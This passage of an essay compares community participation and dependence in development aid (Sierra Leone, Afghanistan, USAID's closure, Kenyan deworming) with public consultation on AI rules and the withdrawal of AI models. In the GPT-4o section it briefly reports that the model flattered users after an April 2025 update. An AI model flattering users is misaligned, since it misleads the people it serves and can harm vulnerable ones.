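Casey and colleagues tested for elite capture in Sierra Leone by giving each village a large plastic tarpaulin, which people could use to dry the village's grain or to patch one family's roof. Five months later, 90% of villages had used it. Of those, 86% had used it for a public purpose, while fewer than 3% of all villages had put it on somebody's roof. GoBifo made no difference to these figures. Capture was therefore low, though J-PAL's *Community-Driven Development in Sierra Leone* adds the condition "at least as measured by" the tarpaulin. The condition matters because cash is easier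 to hide than a tarpaulin on the chief's roof, which everyone in the village can see.

In Afghanistan, researchers found more capture and a way to reduce it. The National Solidarity Program gave villages much larger grants, about $33,000 on average. Residents elected a council by secret ballot, and half of its members had to be women. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov studied it in 500 villages. Among the villages that took part, they randomly varied how residents selected projects. Some villages held a secret vote, while others held a meeting and left the final decision to the council.

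Casey reports that voting by secret ballot reduced the influence of elite men on the type of project, and that the chosen sites were farther from the headman's house. A likely reason is that landlords may punish tenants who contradict them in a meeting but cannot see how those tenants vote. The secret ballot did not measurably increase the benefits that households received.

The Afghan programme also did somewhat more for women than GoBifo. Of the 82 outcomes related to women that Casey counts, 32% improved at least marginally, far more than chance would explain. Girls attended school about a quarter of a day more each week, and the share of women who reported voting in parliamentary elections rose by six percentage points. The average effect was still tiny, about 3% of a standard deviation, and there was little sign that women had more influence over decisions at home.

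Creating a new council could also do harm. When the researchers put elected councils in charge of distributing food aid, the councils reached the poor better than traditional leaders did. But in villages with an elected council that lacked clear authority over the food, more of it disappeared than in villages with traditional leaders alone, possibly because people could not tell whom to hold responsible.

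*Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013), a World Bank review of almost 500 studies, found that the people who take part in local projects tend to be richer, better educated, male and politically connected. Poor people often benefit less, especially in remote and very unequal places. Communities seem to build and maintain small facilities somewhat better than governments, but the groups that form around a project tend to dissolve when its money runs out. Mansuri and Rao, who worked for the World Bank, also found that most of its participatory projects paid too little attention to local conditions and had poor systems for learning from results.

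In Rao's summary, participation "works best as a sandwich", with residents' involvement below and supervision from above. In an Indonesian experiment with village roads, for example, researchers handed out invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by 40%, but about as much money went missing as before. A guaranteed government audit reduced the missing share by 8 percentage points.

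### Can consultation be a formality?

Some critics think participation mainly makes people accept decisions others have already made. The best-known statement of this view is *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), a collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari. One contributor, the anthropologist David Mosse, had worked on a farming project in western India. Villagers there learned what the project could supply and asked for that, so the project's plans appeared to come from them. Mansuri and Rao found little research on facilitators, but in the few studies they cite, people often told facilitators what they thought the facilitators wanted to hear.

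Another experiment, in Indonesia, shows how consultation can increase support for a decision without changing it much. Usually, about 48 village representatives chose a project. The economist Benjamin Olken arranged for some villages to hold a direct vote instead, with an average turnout of about 807. The type and location of the projects hardly changed, but residents of the villages that voted were much more satisfied. They thought the choice was fairer and expected to benefit more from the project.

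A generous interpretation of this result is that people value having a vote even when their side would have won anyway. But a helper could exploit the same effect by holding votes only when it expects the result it wants. Participants' satisfaction alone therefore doesn't show that they had any influence.

Participation also takes time. Casey compares it to a tax that falls hardest on the poor, because project rules require the poorest residents to attend meetings when they could be working. In another Indonesian study, residents met to rank their neighbours from poorest to richest, and their rankings got worse as the meeting went on.

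The best reply to the critics is that a village with a latrine and a midwife's post is better off, even if the chief still runs the meetings. Casey considers it an important achievement to deliver such facilities cheaply in some of the world's most difficult places. That is right, and donors should not withhold grants because they do not also transform local politics. But this argument supports the grants without establishing how many meetings they require. A trial could settle this by giving some villages a grant with many meetings and others the same grant with few. Casey also calls for a trial comparing villages with local governments, which nobody had run when the review appeared.

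### Four levels of influence

People can influence a helper's decision in several ways:

- They *inform* the helper when they describe their needs or opinions and the helper decides alone.
- They *choose among options* when the helper draws up the alternatives and accepts their choice.
- They *set the agenda* when they can add alternatives that the helper did not offer.
- They *hold a veto* when the helper cannot go ahead without their consent.

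Villagers can influence what an agency builds in their village in four ways. They inform the agency when they answer a survey about their problems, and they choose among options when they vote between a well and a clinic. They set the agenda if they can propose a bridge instead, and they hold a veto if they can stop the project. GoBifo's villages could set the agenda within broad limits and choose among options, but the district council held a veto because their plans needed its approval.

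A consultation is better judged by whether the decision would have been different without it than by how much influence it gives people. If everyone in the village wants a well and the agency had already planned one, a vote does not change what the agency builds. A survey gives villagers less influence, but it can change a great deal if it reveals that the existing well is poisoned.

Many villages in Sierra Leone probably chose different projects from those a single national plan would have given them. Casey notes that in most programmes of this kind, the most popular type of project takes only about a third of the money. A planner who funded only that type in every village would therefore have departed from residents' choices for about two-thirds of the spending. A well-informed district official might have matched those choices more closely, but nobody has measured by how much.

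Including women in the discussion probably changed the choice less. In the 2005 survey, 25% of women and 28% of men in the Sierra Leonean villages put education first, and 13% of women and 11% of men put water and sanitation first. The young and the old also had similar priorities. Women still had good reasons to want a say, for example over where to put the latrine, but the project had few disagreements between men and women to settle.

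### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

AI companies write long documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its model Claude, and OpenAI has a "Model Spec" for the models behind ChatGPT. According to an article in Lawfare, an online law and security publication, employees write most of the text, with some advice from outsiders. Another Lawfare article criticizes the process as opaque and unsettled, and says that models reflect the views of "a handful of employees."

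In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried an alternative. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative of the country, what rules an AI should follow. Participants voted online, in English, on short statements and could add their own for others to vote on. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "Public" constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own "Standard" constitution.

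This let the researchers measure the effect of the public's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model with the Public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Participants disagreed less than one might expect from American politics, though partly because the researchers kept the statements that most people supported.

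The experiment is the closest an AI developer has come to the trial in Sierra Leone, because it compared a model with public input to one without it. It provides less evidence about which rules mattered, since the constitutions differed in many ways at once. Participants might also have wanted more than a lower bias score. The researchers could have asked the same 1,000 people to compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which.

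The participants could set the agenda for an experimental model, but Anthropic decided whether and how to use the results in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had made a real but small change by adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, contrasts it with the much shorter 2023 version, which drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

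### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

After pilot studies with about 1,000 people, OpenAI published a larger effort to connect public opinion to its rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population. Participants could explain their views in their own language, but they had to be able to read English. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in other languages, so this requirement probably excluded many of the people who use the model.

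Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might make, which OpenAI chose because people might disagree about the right response. For each request, participants ranked four answers from AI models, gave their reasons, and wrote some criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, to see where the company's rules and the public's preferences differed.

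On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is high but leaves plenty of disagreement. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure also depends on how the model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than public support for the rules.

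OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, they inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read millions of comments, so OpenAI expects to rely more on automation as it consults more people.

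OpenAI's staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting some on grounds of principle or practicality. They had reason to keep this control, because a participant who ranks four political messages judges each one alone and is unlikely to consider what would happen if somebody used ChatGPT to send a million of them. However, OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether they would have recognised them as their own. It also published the results before the new rules took effect, so it had not measured whether the rules improved ChatGPT's answers.

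OpenAI says it is investing in methods like this partly to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. Participants had little control by the standards of the village projects, because their choices among answers only informed the people who decided on the rules. The Afghan villagers who voted by secret ballot had more control, because the programme built what they chose.

### Anthropic's large surveys of 2026

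Anthropic has since consulted far more people about much broader questions. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* calls this probably the largest and most multilingual study to use open-ended interviews. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, which dates the results to March 2026, finds the claim plausible.

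The range of languages is a clear improvement on OpenAI's survey, and the open questions let people raise subjects that the company had not listed. People who began by asking for help with email often explained, when the interviewer asked why, that they wanted more time with their families. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the first answer. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable, which 27% of participants mentioned.

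But the interviewer asked about people's hopes and fears for AI in general, not which of several possible rules they would choose for Claude. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, so the product under discussion helped interpret what its users said. People could check Claude's sorting by categorizing a random sample of the interviews themselves and comparing the results.

All of the participants were also Claude users. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a second survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who do not use AI, and weighted the answers to match the population. Among people who do not use AI, 70% worried that it would take jobs, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. The heaviest users, about 6% of Americans, were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. Even if nobody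 is silenced, a consultation open only to users will over-represent the views of such people, much as village meetings over-represent the views of wealthy and educated men.

Americans in the survey wanted more control over AI companies than any of these consultations offers. Only 15% trusted the companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. Asked for the best ways to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Liability would let people harmed by AI ask a court to make the company pay, which they cannot do by answering a survey.

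In reporting the results, Anthropic mentions its own proposals for mandatory independent safety tests and for letting the government block dangerous systems. It calls these proposals relevant to the findings but does not claim that the survey led to them, and it names no change to Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding that hardly anyone trusts companies like it, but publishing it does not give respondents any more influence over what the company does.

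### Would the decision have been different?

The table compares what participants in each case could do with the evidence that they changed something.

| Case | Highest level of influence | Evidence of a different decision |
|---|---|---|
| GoBifo villages, Sierra Leone | Set the agenda | Likely, since villages chose varied projects |
| Secret ballots, Afghanistan | Chose among options | Strong, from a randomised comparison with meetings |
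| Direct votes, Indonesia | Chose among options | Little change in projects, more satisfaction |
| Public constitution, Anthropic | Set the agenda for an experimental model | Strong for that model, one principle for Claude 3 |
| Collective alignment, OpenAI | Informed | Some new rules, with no measured effect on ChatGPT |
| Interviews with Claude users | Informed | Participants had no specific decision to influence |
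| Survey of Americans, Anthropic | Informed | No change to Claude reported |

None of these people could veto the project or the model, though a village could presumably have declined a grant. The number of participants is also a poor measure of their influence. Anthropic interviewed about 80 times as many people as took part in its public constitution experiment, but it asked only the experiment's participants to write rules.

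OpenAI's case is the hardest to judge. The company adopted changes that it traced to participants' answers, which is more than the surveys achieved. But its reviewers considered those answers alongside changes already in progress, so it is unclear which changes OpenAI would have made anyway.

For AI systems built for a specific place, asking the intended users could make a bigger difference. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) describes a Google system that checked photographs taken at clinics in Thailand for diabetic eye disease. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, and it could not handle many of the poorer ones from the clinics. Busy nurses had to take more photographs, and slow internet connections made this harder. Okolo argues that involving nurses and patients before deployment could have prevented these oversights. That is probably true of the internet connections,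 which any nurse could have described. But the nurses might not have known that the system needed sharper images, and testing it on a hundred photographs from the clinics would have been a surer way to find out.

Questions about a chatbot's general rules rarely have a correct answer that a test could reveal, so public opinion should count for more in setting them. A developer could find out at little cost how much difference public input makes. Suppose OpenAI's staff drafted rules for 40 disputed situations, such as how bluntly to criticise a conspiracy theory, and sealed the drafts. The company could then pick 20 at random and let a representative group of users write alternatives and vote on them by secret ballot, in their own languages. If the company promised in advance to adopt the winners, the group would set the agenda and make real decisions. Comparing the winners with the sealed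 drafts would show how often the public wanted something different.

The company would need to exclude some questions from the vote, such as whether the model should help people make weapons, and publish the list of exclusions before voting began. Otherwise it could remove a question if it disliked how the vote was going, as a headman might end a meeting that was about to choose a site he opposed for the well.

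## Programmes and AI services withdrawn at short notice

None of the people AI companies consulted could stop a company from withdrawing its model. Aid recipients can rarely stop a donor from ending a programme either. In 2025 the United States took less than six months to close USAID, then the world's largest aid agency, and many of the organisations it funded had to stop work almost at once.

### How USAID closed

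On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump froze foreign development aid for 90 days pending a review. Four days later the State Department ordered existing projects to stop work. Roots of Development's *USAID Freeze Timeline* lists a few exceptions, including emergency food and military finance for Israel and Egypt. On 28 January the department issued temporary waivers for life-saving humanitarian work. But KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* reports that health programmes with waivers still had trouble getting permission to restart and getting paid.

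In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the completed review had eliminated about 5,200 of USAID's 6,200 programmes, or 83% (ABC News, *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete*). The agency formally closed on 1 July. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Guts Foreign Aid* (2025) criticises the review for having no stated method and no process for weighing the dangers of stopping programmes abruptly.

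The 83% is a share of programmes, not of money. Early leaked lists suggested that officials had cancelled 71% of USAID's HIV awards, but those awards made up only about 24% of the planned budget of PEPFAR, the American programme that supports HIV services in 55 countries. PEPFAR also spends money through other agencies, which explains part of the difference.

### Which HIV services stopped

PEPFAR's records give the best measurements of what happened next. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from 31,628 clinics and community sites.

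| PEPFAR-supported service or staff | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment (July to September) | −1% |
| HIV tests | −18% |
| People starting treatment | −24% |
| Frontline health workers | −24% |
| People starting medicine to prevent HIV | −33% |

Outreach declined first. Recorded HIV tests fell by 44% at community sites between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, compared with 13% at clinics that reported in every quarter. Some of the drop may reflect unreported tests, because PEPFAR's data do not distinguish zeros from missing entries. Spending on condoms and lubricant fell by 93%.

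Treatment continued for several reasons. Half the patients had received six months of medicine at their latest visit, and another 36% three to five months' worth, so most could get through the worst of the disruption without a new supply. The American waivers covered treatment but not most prevention. Governments also moved staff and money to keep treatment going. HEJNU's *Global HIV funding suffers biggest annual drop in two decades* reports that low- and middle-income countries raised their own HIV spending by 4% in 2025, bringing it to nearly 60% of the total. This limited the fall in total HIV funding to 6%, even though foreign funding fell by 18%, according to The Financial Express's *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*.

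The 1% figure partly reflects the past, since most people on treatment had started it years earlier. If fewer people get tested, fewer will start treatment, and the total will eventually fall. Honermann and colleagues also could not trace about 442,000 patients whose clinics stopped reporting. Newly reporting clinics had 371,000 patients, but fewer than half of the areas that lost a clinic gained a new one.

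### Predicted deaths and measured harm

The best-known forecast is that the end of USAID will cause 14 million extra deaths by 2030. It comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), which first compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 with USAID's spending per person. The comparison controlled for fixed differences between countries and for factors such as income, sanitation and health spending. Death rates were 15% lower when USAID spent at least $7.10 per person a year than when it spent less than $1.97.

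They then simulated two futures, one in which funding stayed at its 2023 level and one in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and ended in 2026. The second had 14.1 million more deaths, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

The weak point is the estimate of USAID's past effect, which implies that the agency prevented 92 million deaths in 21 years. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calculates that about 160 million more people would have died if the death rate at each age had stayed at its 2001 level. It is hard to believe that one agency, which provided about a sixth of the world's aid at its peak, was responsible for 58% of this progress, when economic growth and governments' own health services also contributed.

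The researchers compared countries with different levels of funding, so Reason magazine goes too far in saying that they merely matched two global trends. They also found no link between funding and deaths from injuries, which health aid should barely affect. A likelier problem is that other donors increased their spending in the same places at the same time, so the calculation attributed some of their results to USAID.

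A later forecast from the same two research institutions adds to the doubt. It estimates 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if aid from all donors falls by 11% a year, as cited in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*. At that rate aid would halve in six years, a much larger loss than USAID's whole budget, yet this forecast predicts fewer deaths than the earlier one.

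Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, used a simpler method, multiplying the dollars cut by the lives each dollar saves. If a programme saves one life for every $5,000, cutting $1 billion would lead to 200,000 deaths. They estimated 500,000 to 1 million deaths from the fall in spending, or 670,000 to 1.6 million from the fall in money committed. Cavalcanti and colleagues predicted 1.8 million for 2025 alone. Kenny and Sandefur's lower estimates are more believable because they are based on what particular programmes achieve, but they are still predictions rather than counts.

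For HIV, the first year went better than many models had predicted. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illness in 2025, among the lowest figures in more than 30 years. But that number also comes from modelling, and Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions* calls it surprising given that testing had dropped by nearly a quarter. Someone who misses a diagnosis in 2025 may not die until years later.

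*Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions that had received more and less USAID support. After the cuts to USAID, conflict rose by 12.3% over roughly ten months in the regions that had relied on it most, and deaths in battle rose by 9.3%, according to Grist's *Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed*.

Reporters have found cases that contradict the American government's repeated claim that nobody died because of the closure. ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an Associated Press article, describes deaths of pregnant women and babies in Nepal after nutrition and prenatal programmes lost funding, and of children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food aid. The total number of deaths cannot be worked out from such cases, and it may never be known, because many of the workers who recorded deaths also lost their jobs.

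### What dependence means

Recipients *depend* on help when they have lost, or never built, an alternative they would need if the help stopped. A shopkeeper who earns $100 a month alone and $130 with an AI adviser benefits from the adviser, but does not depend on it if earnings would return to $100 after it was withdrawn. The shopkeeper would be dependent if they had forgotten how to keep accounts while using the adviser and earned only $80 once it was gone.

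Unlike that shopkeeper, who lost an alternative, many HIV patients never had one. UNAIDS reports that many heavily indebted African countries relied on foreign aid for more than 90% of their HIV programmes. Many of their patients would have died without the donors, so their dependence does not show that the help was a mistake. It does mean that a donor who wants to leave must first make sure somebody else can supply the medicine.

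### Charging for deworming pills in Kenya

Donors often try to prevent dependence by requiring projects to become *sustainable*, meaning that recipients or their governments eventually take over the cost. In *The Illusion of Sustainability*, Kremer and Miguel (2007) tested this demand with a charity in western Kenya that gave schoolchildren pills against intestinal worms. In 2001 the charity began charging families at 25 randomly chosen schools and kept the pills free at 25 others. The fee averaged about $0.30 per child, well below the full cost of treatment.

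About 75% of children took the pills where they were free, but only 18% did where families had to pay. In a school district with 1,000 children, the fee would raise $54 and leave 570 more children untreated. The fee also did not direct the pills to those who needed them most, since children with worm infections were no more likely to pay than others.

This is partly because treating one child also protects the neighbours, who catch fewer worms. A family that buys the treatment pays the whole fee but gets only some of the benefit. Kremer and Miguel also tried health lessons, which a donor could pay for once before leaving, but the lessons did not change the children's behaviour.

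Researchers still dispute how much mass deworming improves children's health and schooling, so the 570 untreated children may have lost less than the programme's supporters believe. But the fee reduced take-up either way, and Cohen and Dupas (2010) found a similar effect in Kenya for bed nets, which have much clearer benefits. Raising the price from zero to $0.60 cut take-up by 60 percentage points. Free help also doesn't necessarily make people unwilling to pay later. In another Kenyan experiment, Dupas (2014) found that families who had received a large subsidy for one net were more willing to buy a second a year later.

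Donors who insist on sustainability can do harm if they abandon a cheap, effective service because it needs funding every year. This insistence can also lead them to prefer a training course, which has a clear end, to a supply of pills. Requiring sustainability makes more sense for a village pump or a piece of software, which will stop working if nobody local can repair it.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

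On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which had flattered users after an update that April. Many people objected, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He later promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now offered much of the warmth people had liked, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Software developers could use GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' products use its models.

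These reasons are sensible, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably several hundred thousand people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. There was also an argument for retiring the model sooner, because several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. In its announcement, the company stressed usage instead.

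*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, while others felt attached to it as a companion. Being denied a choice made both groups angrier. The posts come from people who protested, so they cannot show how common either complaint was among users.

A writer who used GPT-4o to edit drafts lost something but did not depend on it, because they could switch to another chatbot the same afternoon, perhaps with some irritation. A lonely person who had stopped seeing friends because the model was easier company might well have depended on it. Nobody has published measurements of how such people fared after February.

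### Countries that lost access

Italy offers better evidence of what happens when a chatbot is withdrawn. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily work of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done. However, ChatGPT was only four months old, which gave few people time to forget how to work without it, and some Italians bypassed the block.

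In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, which it did not officially serve, that it would block their access to its API from 9 July, giving them about two weeks to move. Chinese AI companies quickly offered them free credits and help with switching, so many had a ready substitute. A small health charity would probably find two weeks' notice much harder to manage, because even if another model were available, staff would need to check that it gave safe advice in every language their patients used.

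### Software that nobody pays to maintain

Donors have long expected open-source software to outlast their funding, because a government can copy it and keep it. Vota (2026) argues in *NGO Hunger Games* that governments kept the software but nobody planned who would pay its builders. Two charities, Living Goods and Medic, launched an app for community health workers in Kenya's Busia County in 2016. In 2020 the health ministry chose a tool based on the app for nationwide use. The government bought about 110,000 smartphones to run the system, but Vota found no public record of payment to the charities for the software.

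In 2024 the same ministry awarded a ten-year health software contract worth 104.8 billion shillings to a group of companies led by the telecoms firm Safaricom. Kenya pays to maintain that software, but its auditor-general found that the companies, not the state, own it. Kenya can keep the other system but has no visible arrangement to maintain it. Vota has spent years writing proposals for such projects and has an interest in seeing their builders paid, but the point about upkeep is sound. An app can run for months after its programmers leave, then fail when phones need a new operating system or somebody finds a security flaw.

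### Do people lose skills when AI help stops?

The clearest sign that experts can lose a skill comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies (bowel examinations) to highlight possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

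This is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign the centres to AI at random, and the doctors' caseload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it does not prove that AI made the doctors worse.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse when both groups then took an exam without it. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, with the hints written with teachers' help. This group did 127% better in practice than students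 without a chatbot, and not significantly worse in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

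The Turkish students and the programmers failed to build a skill rather than losing one they already had, which is the other kind of dependence. It matters most where people start using AI before they have learned to do the work without it, as a newly trained clinical officer in Nairobi might. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out how quickly they regain a skill with practice.

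### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it preserves | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Time to find a substitute | Plausible, with no direct test |
| Portable data | Records and past conversations | No measured benefit after a closure |
| Open-weight model | The model itself | Certain to preserve access, but not the service around it |
| Local staff, stocks and budgets | Delivery of the service | Good, from HIV treatment in 2025, but not from a trial |
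| Retained human skill | The ability to work without help | A randomised trial with students, over a few weeks |

The case for giving notice rests mostly on common sense. A summary published by the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where Rohner works, suggests that the violence in Africa followed from the cuts being sudden rather than gradual. But USAID's cuts were sudden everywhere, so the study could not compare them with gradual ones. Notice is also little help to people who have no alternative, such as a patient with a year's warning but no other source of medicine.

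Portable data solves only part of the problem. ChatGPT users can download their old conversations, but not GPT-4o. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back a charity's copy. Such a copy is the closest AI equivalent to six months of pills in a cupboard. The charity still needs computers, electricity and somebody who can fix the system, and the model will gradually fall behind newer ones. A cheaper precaution is to build a service that can switch between models, as Penda's clinics in Nairobi did.

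Local staff and budgets have the best record in aid. Governments that could pay for HIV treatment and had nurses to provide it kept it going, while outreach that relied on foreign salaries shrank. Rohner and colleagues also found that the rise in violence was much smaller where local institutions were inclusive. Lindsey Moore, a former USAID economist, reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review on an AI analysis of the agency's archive of more than 100,000 evaluations, in which projects seemed to last when they had local owners, secure budgets and trained technicians. In Angola, farmers' cooperatives shared the cost of their service centres from the start, and several centres were covering their own costs when the project ended. But Moore's company sells this kind of analysis, and Moore acknowledges that most of the evaluations took place as projects ended, too early to tell what survived.

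The Turkish trial suggests that an assistant can protect users' skills by making them do some of the thinking. This will annoy users who only want an answer, and it makes little sense for a task that nobody will ever need to do without the assistant. It matters more in a clinic, where the internet may fail during a consultation.

Helpers could test how dependent people have become on a service before it closes. Penda could switch off its tool on one randomly chosen day a month and have physicians review the notes from those days. If officers with two years of AI help made more mistakes on those days than colleagues who had never used it, Penda would know it needed to train those officers before relying further on the tool.

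## How recipients' judgments reach the helper, or fail to

Tanzanian farmers knew that some of the planned villages stood on poor soil, and rejected applicants in Jordan knew that an old car did not make them well off. Neither group could make the helper act on what it knew. Several economists think this is why aid agencies repeat their mistakes. AI companies hear from users far more often than aid agencies hear from recipients, but they still miss much of how their systems affect people.

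### The broken feedback loop

Recipients of foreign aid can't stop buying a bad programme, as a shopper can with a soap they dislike, or vote against the people who run it, as a resident of a dirty street can vote against the mayor. Taxpayers in the donor country could vote against the programme, but they rarely see it. The economist Bertin Martens and colleagues called this a *broken feedback loop* in *The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid* (2002).

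*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) reports interviews with staff at Sida, Sweden's aid agency, in which only 2% said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Supervisors can check spending more easily than project performance, so staff concentrate on spending the budget. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months. Svensson also examined 200 loan programmes that donors had tied to economic reforms, and found no link between a government's willingness to reform and the share of the money it received.

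Consultants and suppliers in the donor country have more influence than recipients do, because they can lobby their own politicians. Journalists also have more influence, because voters learn about distant disasters only from the news. Svensson cites a study of American disaster relief in which a food shortage needed 40,000 times as many casualties as an earthquake to have the same chance of appearing on network news. Svensson acknowledges that much of the other evidence for the theory consists of case studies and anecdotes.

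Martens and colleagues proposed formal evaluation as a substitute for the missing feedback. But Svensson points out that an agency commissioning its own evaluations may prefer weak ones, because a vague result is harder to hold against it. Martens also suggested relying more on charities. In a review for the Independent Institute, Mary Shirley, who worked at the World Bank for 21 years, objects that charities are unelected and have their own aims.

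A better-known repair comes from Uganda, where in the early 1990s the government was sending grants to primary schools, largely with donors' money, but official figures showed no rise in enrolment. Svensson and the economist Ritva Reinikka surveyed 250 schools and found that, on average, only 13% of the grant money had reached them. The government then began publishing the payments in newspapers, so parents and teachers could compare them with what their schools received. By 2001 schools were receiving more than 80% of the money. Uganda was also reforming its school funding in other ways, so publication probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But parents needed to know how much to expect before they could complain that money was missing.

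### Planners and searchers

In *Planners versus Searchers in Foreign Aid*, Easterly (2006) extended the criticism of the broken feedback loop to how aid agencies work more broadly. A *planner* decides at the top what poor people need and tries to supply it. A *searcher* tries something small, finds out whether the people who use it are satisfied, and expands what works. Easterly's main example of planning is a 2005 United Nations proposal with 449 interventions to meet 54 goals. So many agencies shared responsibility for the goals that none would take the blame for missing one. Easterly thinks such plans survive because they please the people who pay for them, who rarely see the results.

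Branko Milanovic, then a World Bank economist, called the choice between planners and searchers a false one. According to the World Bank's *Why doesn't aid work?*, a summary of the debate, he thought that searchers win by definition if planners are incompetent, and that the useful question is how governments can help searchers.

One of Easterly's own examples supports Milanovic. Cato Unbound's *Why Doesn't Aid Work?* (2006), the essay that began the exchange, praises Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers if their children attended school and had health checks. A deputy finance minister designed it, so it seems to be a case of planning from the top. Unlike with most plans, the government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages and asked outside researchers to compare them with others. Children in the programme were ill 23% less often, and the next government kept and expanded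 it. Planning from the top can evidently work if planners arrange to find out when they are wrong.

Easterly's account of aid's record is also too bleak. Steve Radelet of the Center for Global Development replied in the same exchange that health programmes had kept millions of people alive. Mistakes last longer when recipients' feedback doesn't reach the helper, but some projects can still succeed.

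### When field staff do better than targets

If recipients cannot reach head office, staff who live near them may be able to pass on what the recipients know. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, tested whether giving such staff more freedom improves projects. Honig collected agencies' own success ratings for more than 9,000 aid projects, converted them to a six-point scale, and scored how much freedom each agency had from the politicians who oversee it. Agencies that fear their parliament tend to demand more numbers from field staff, because the agencies need results to report.

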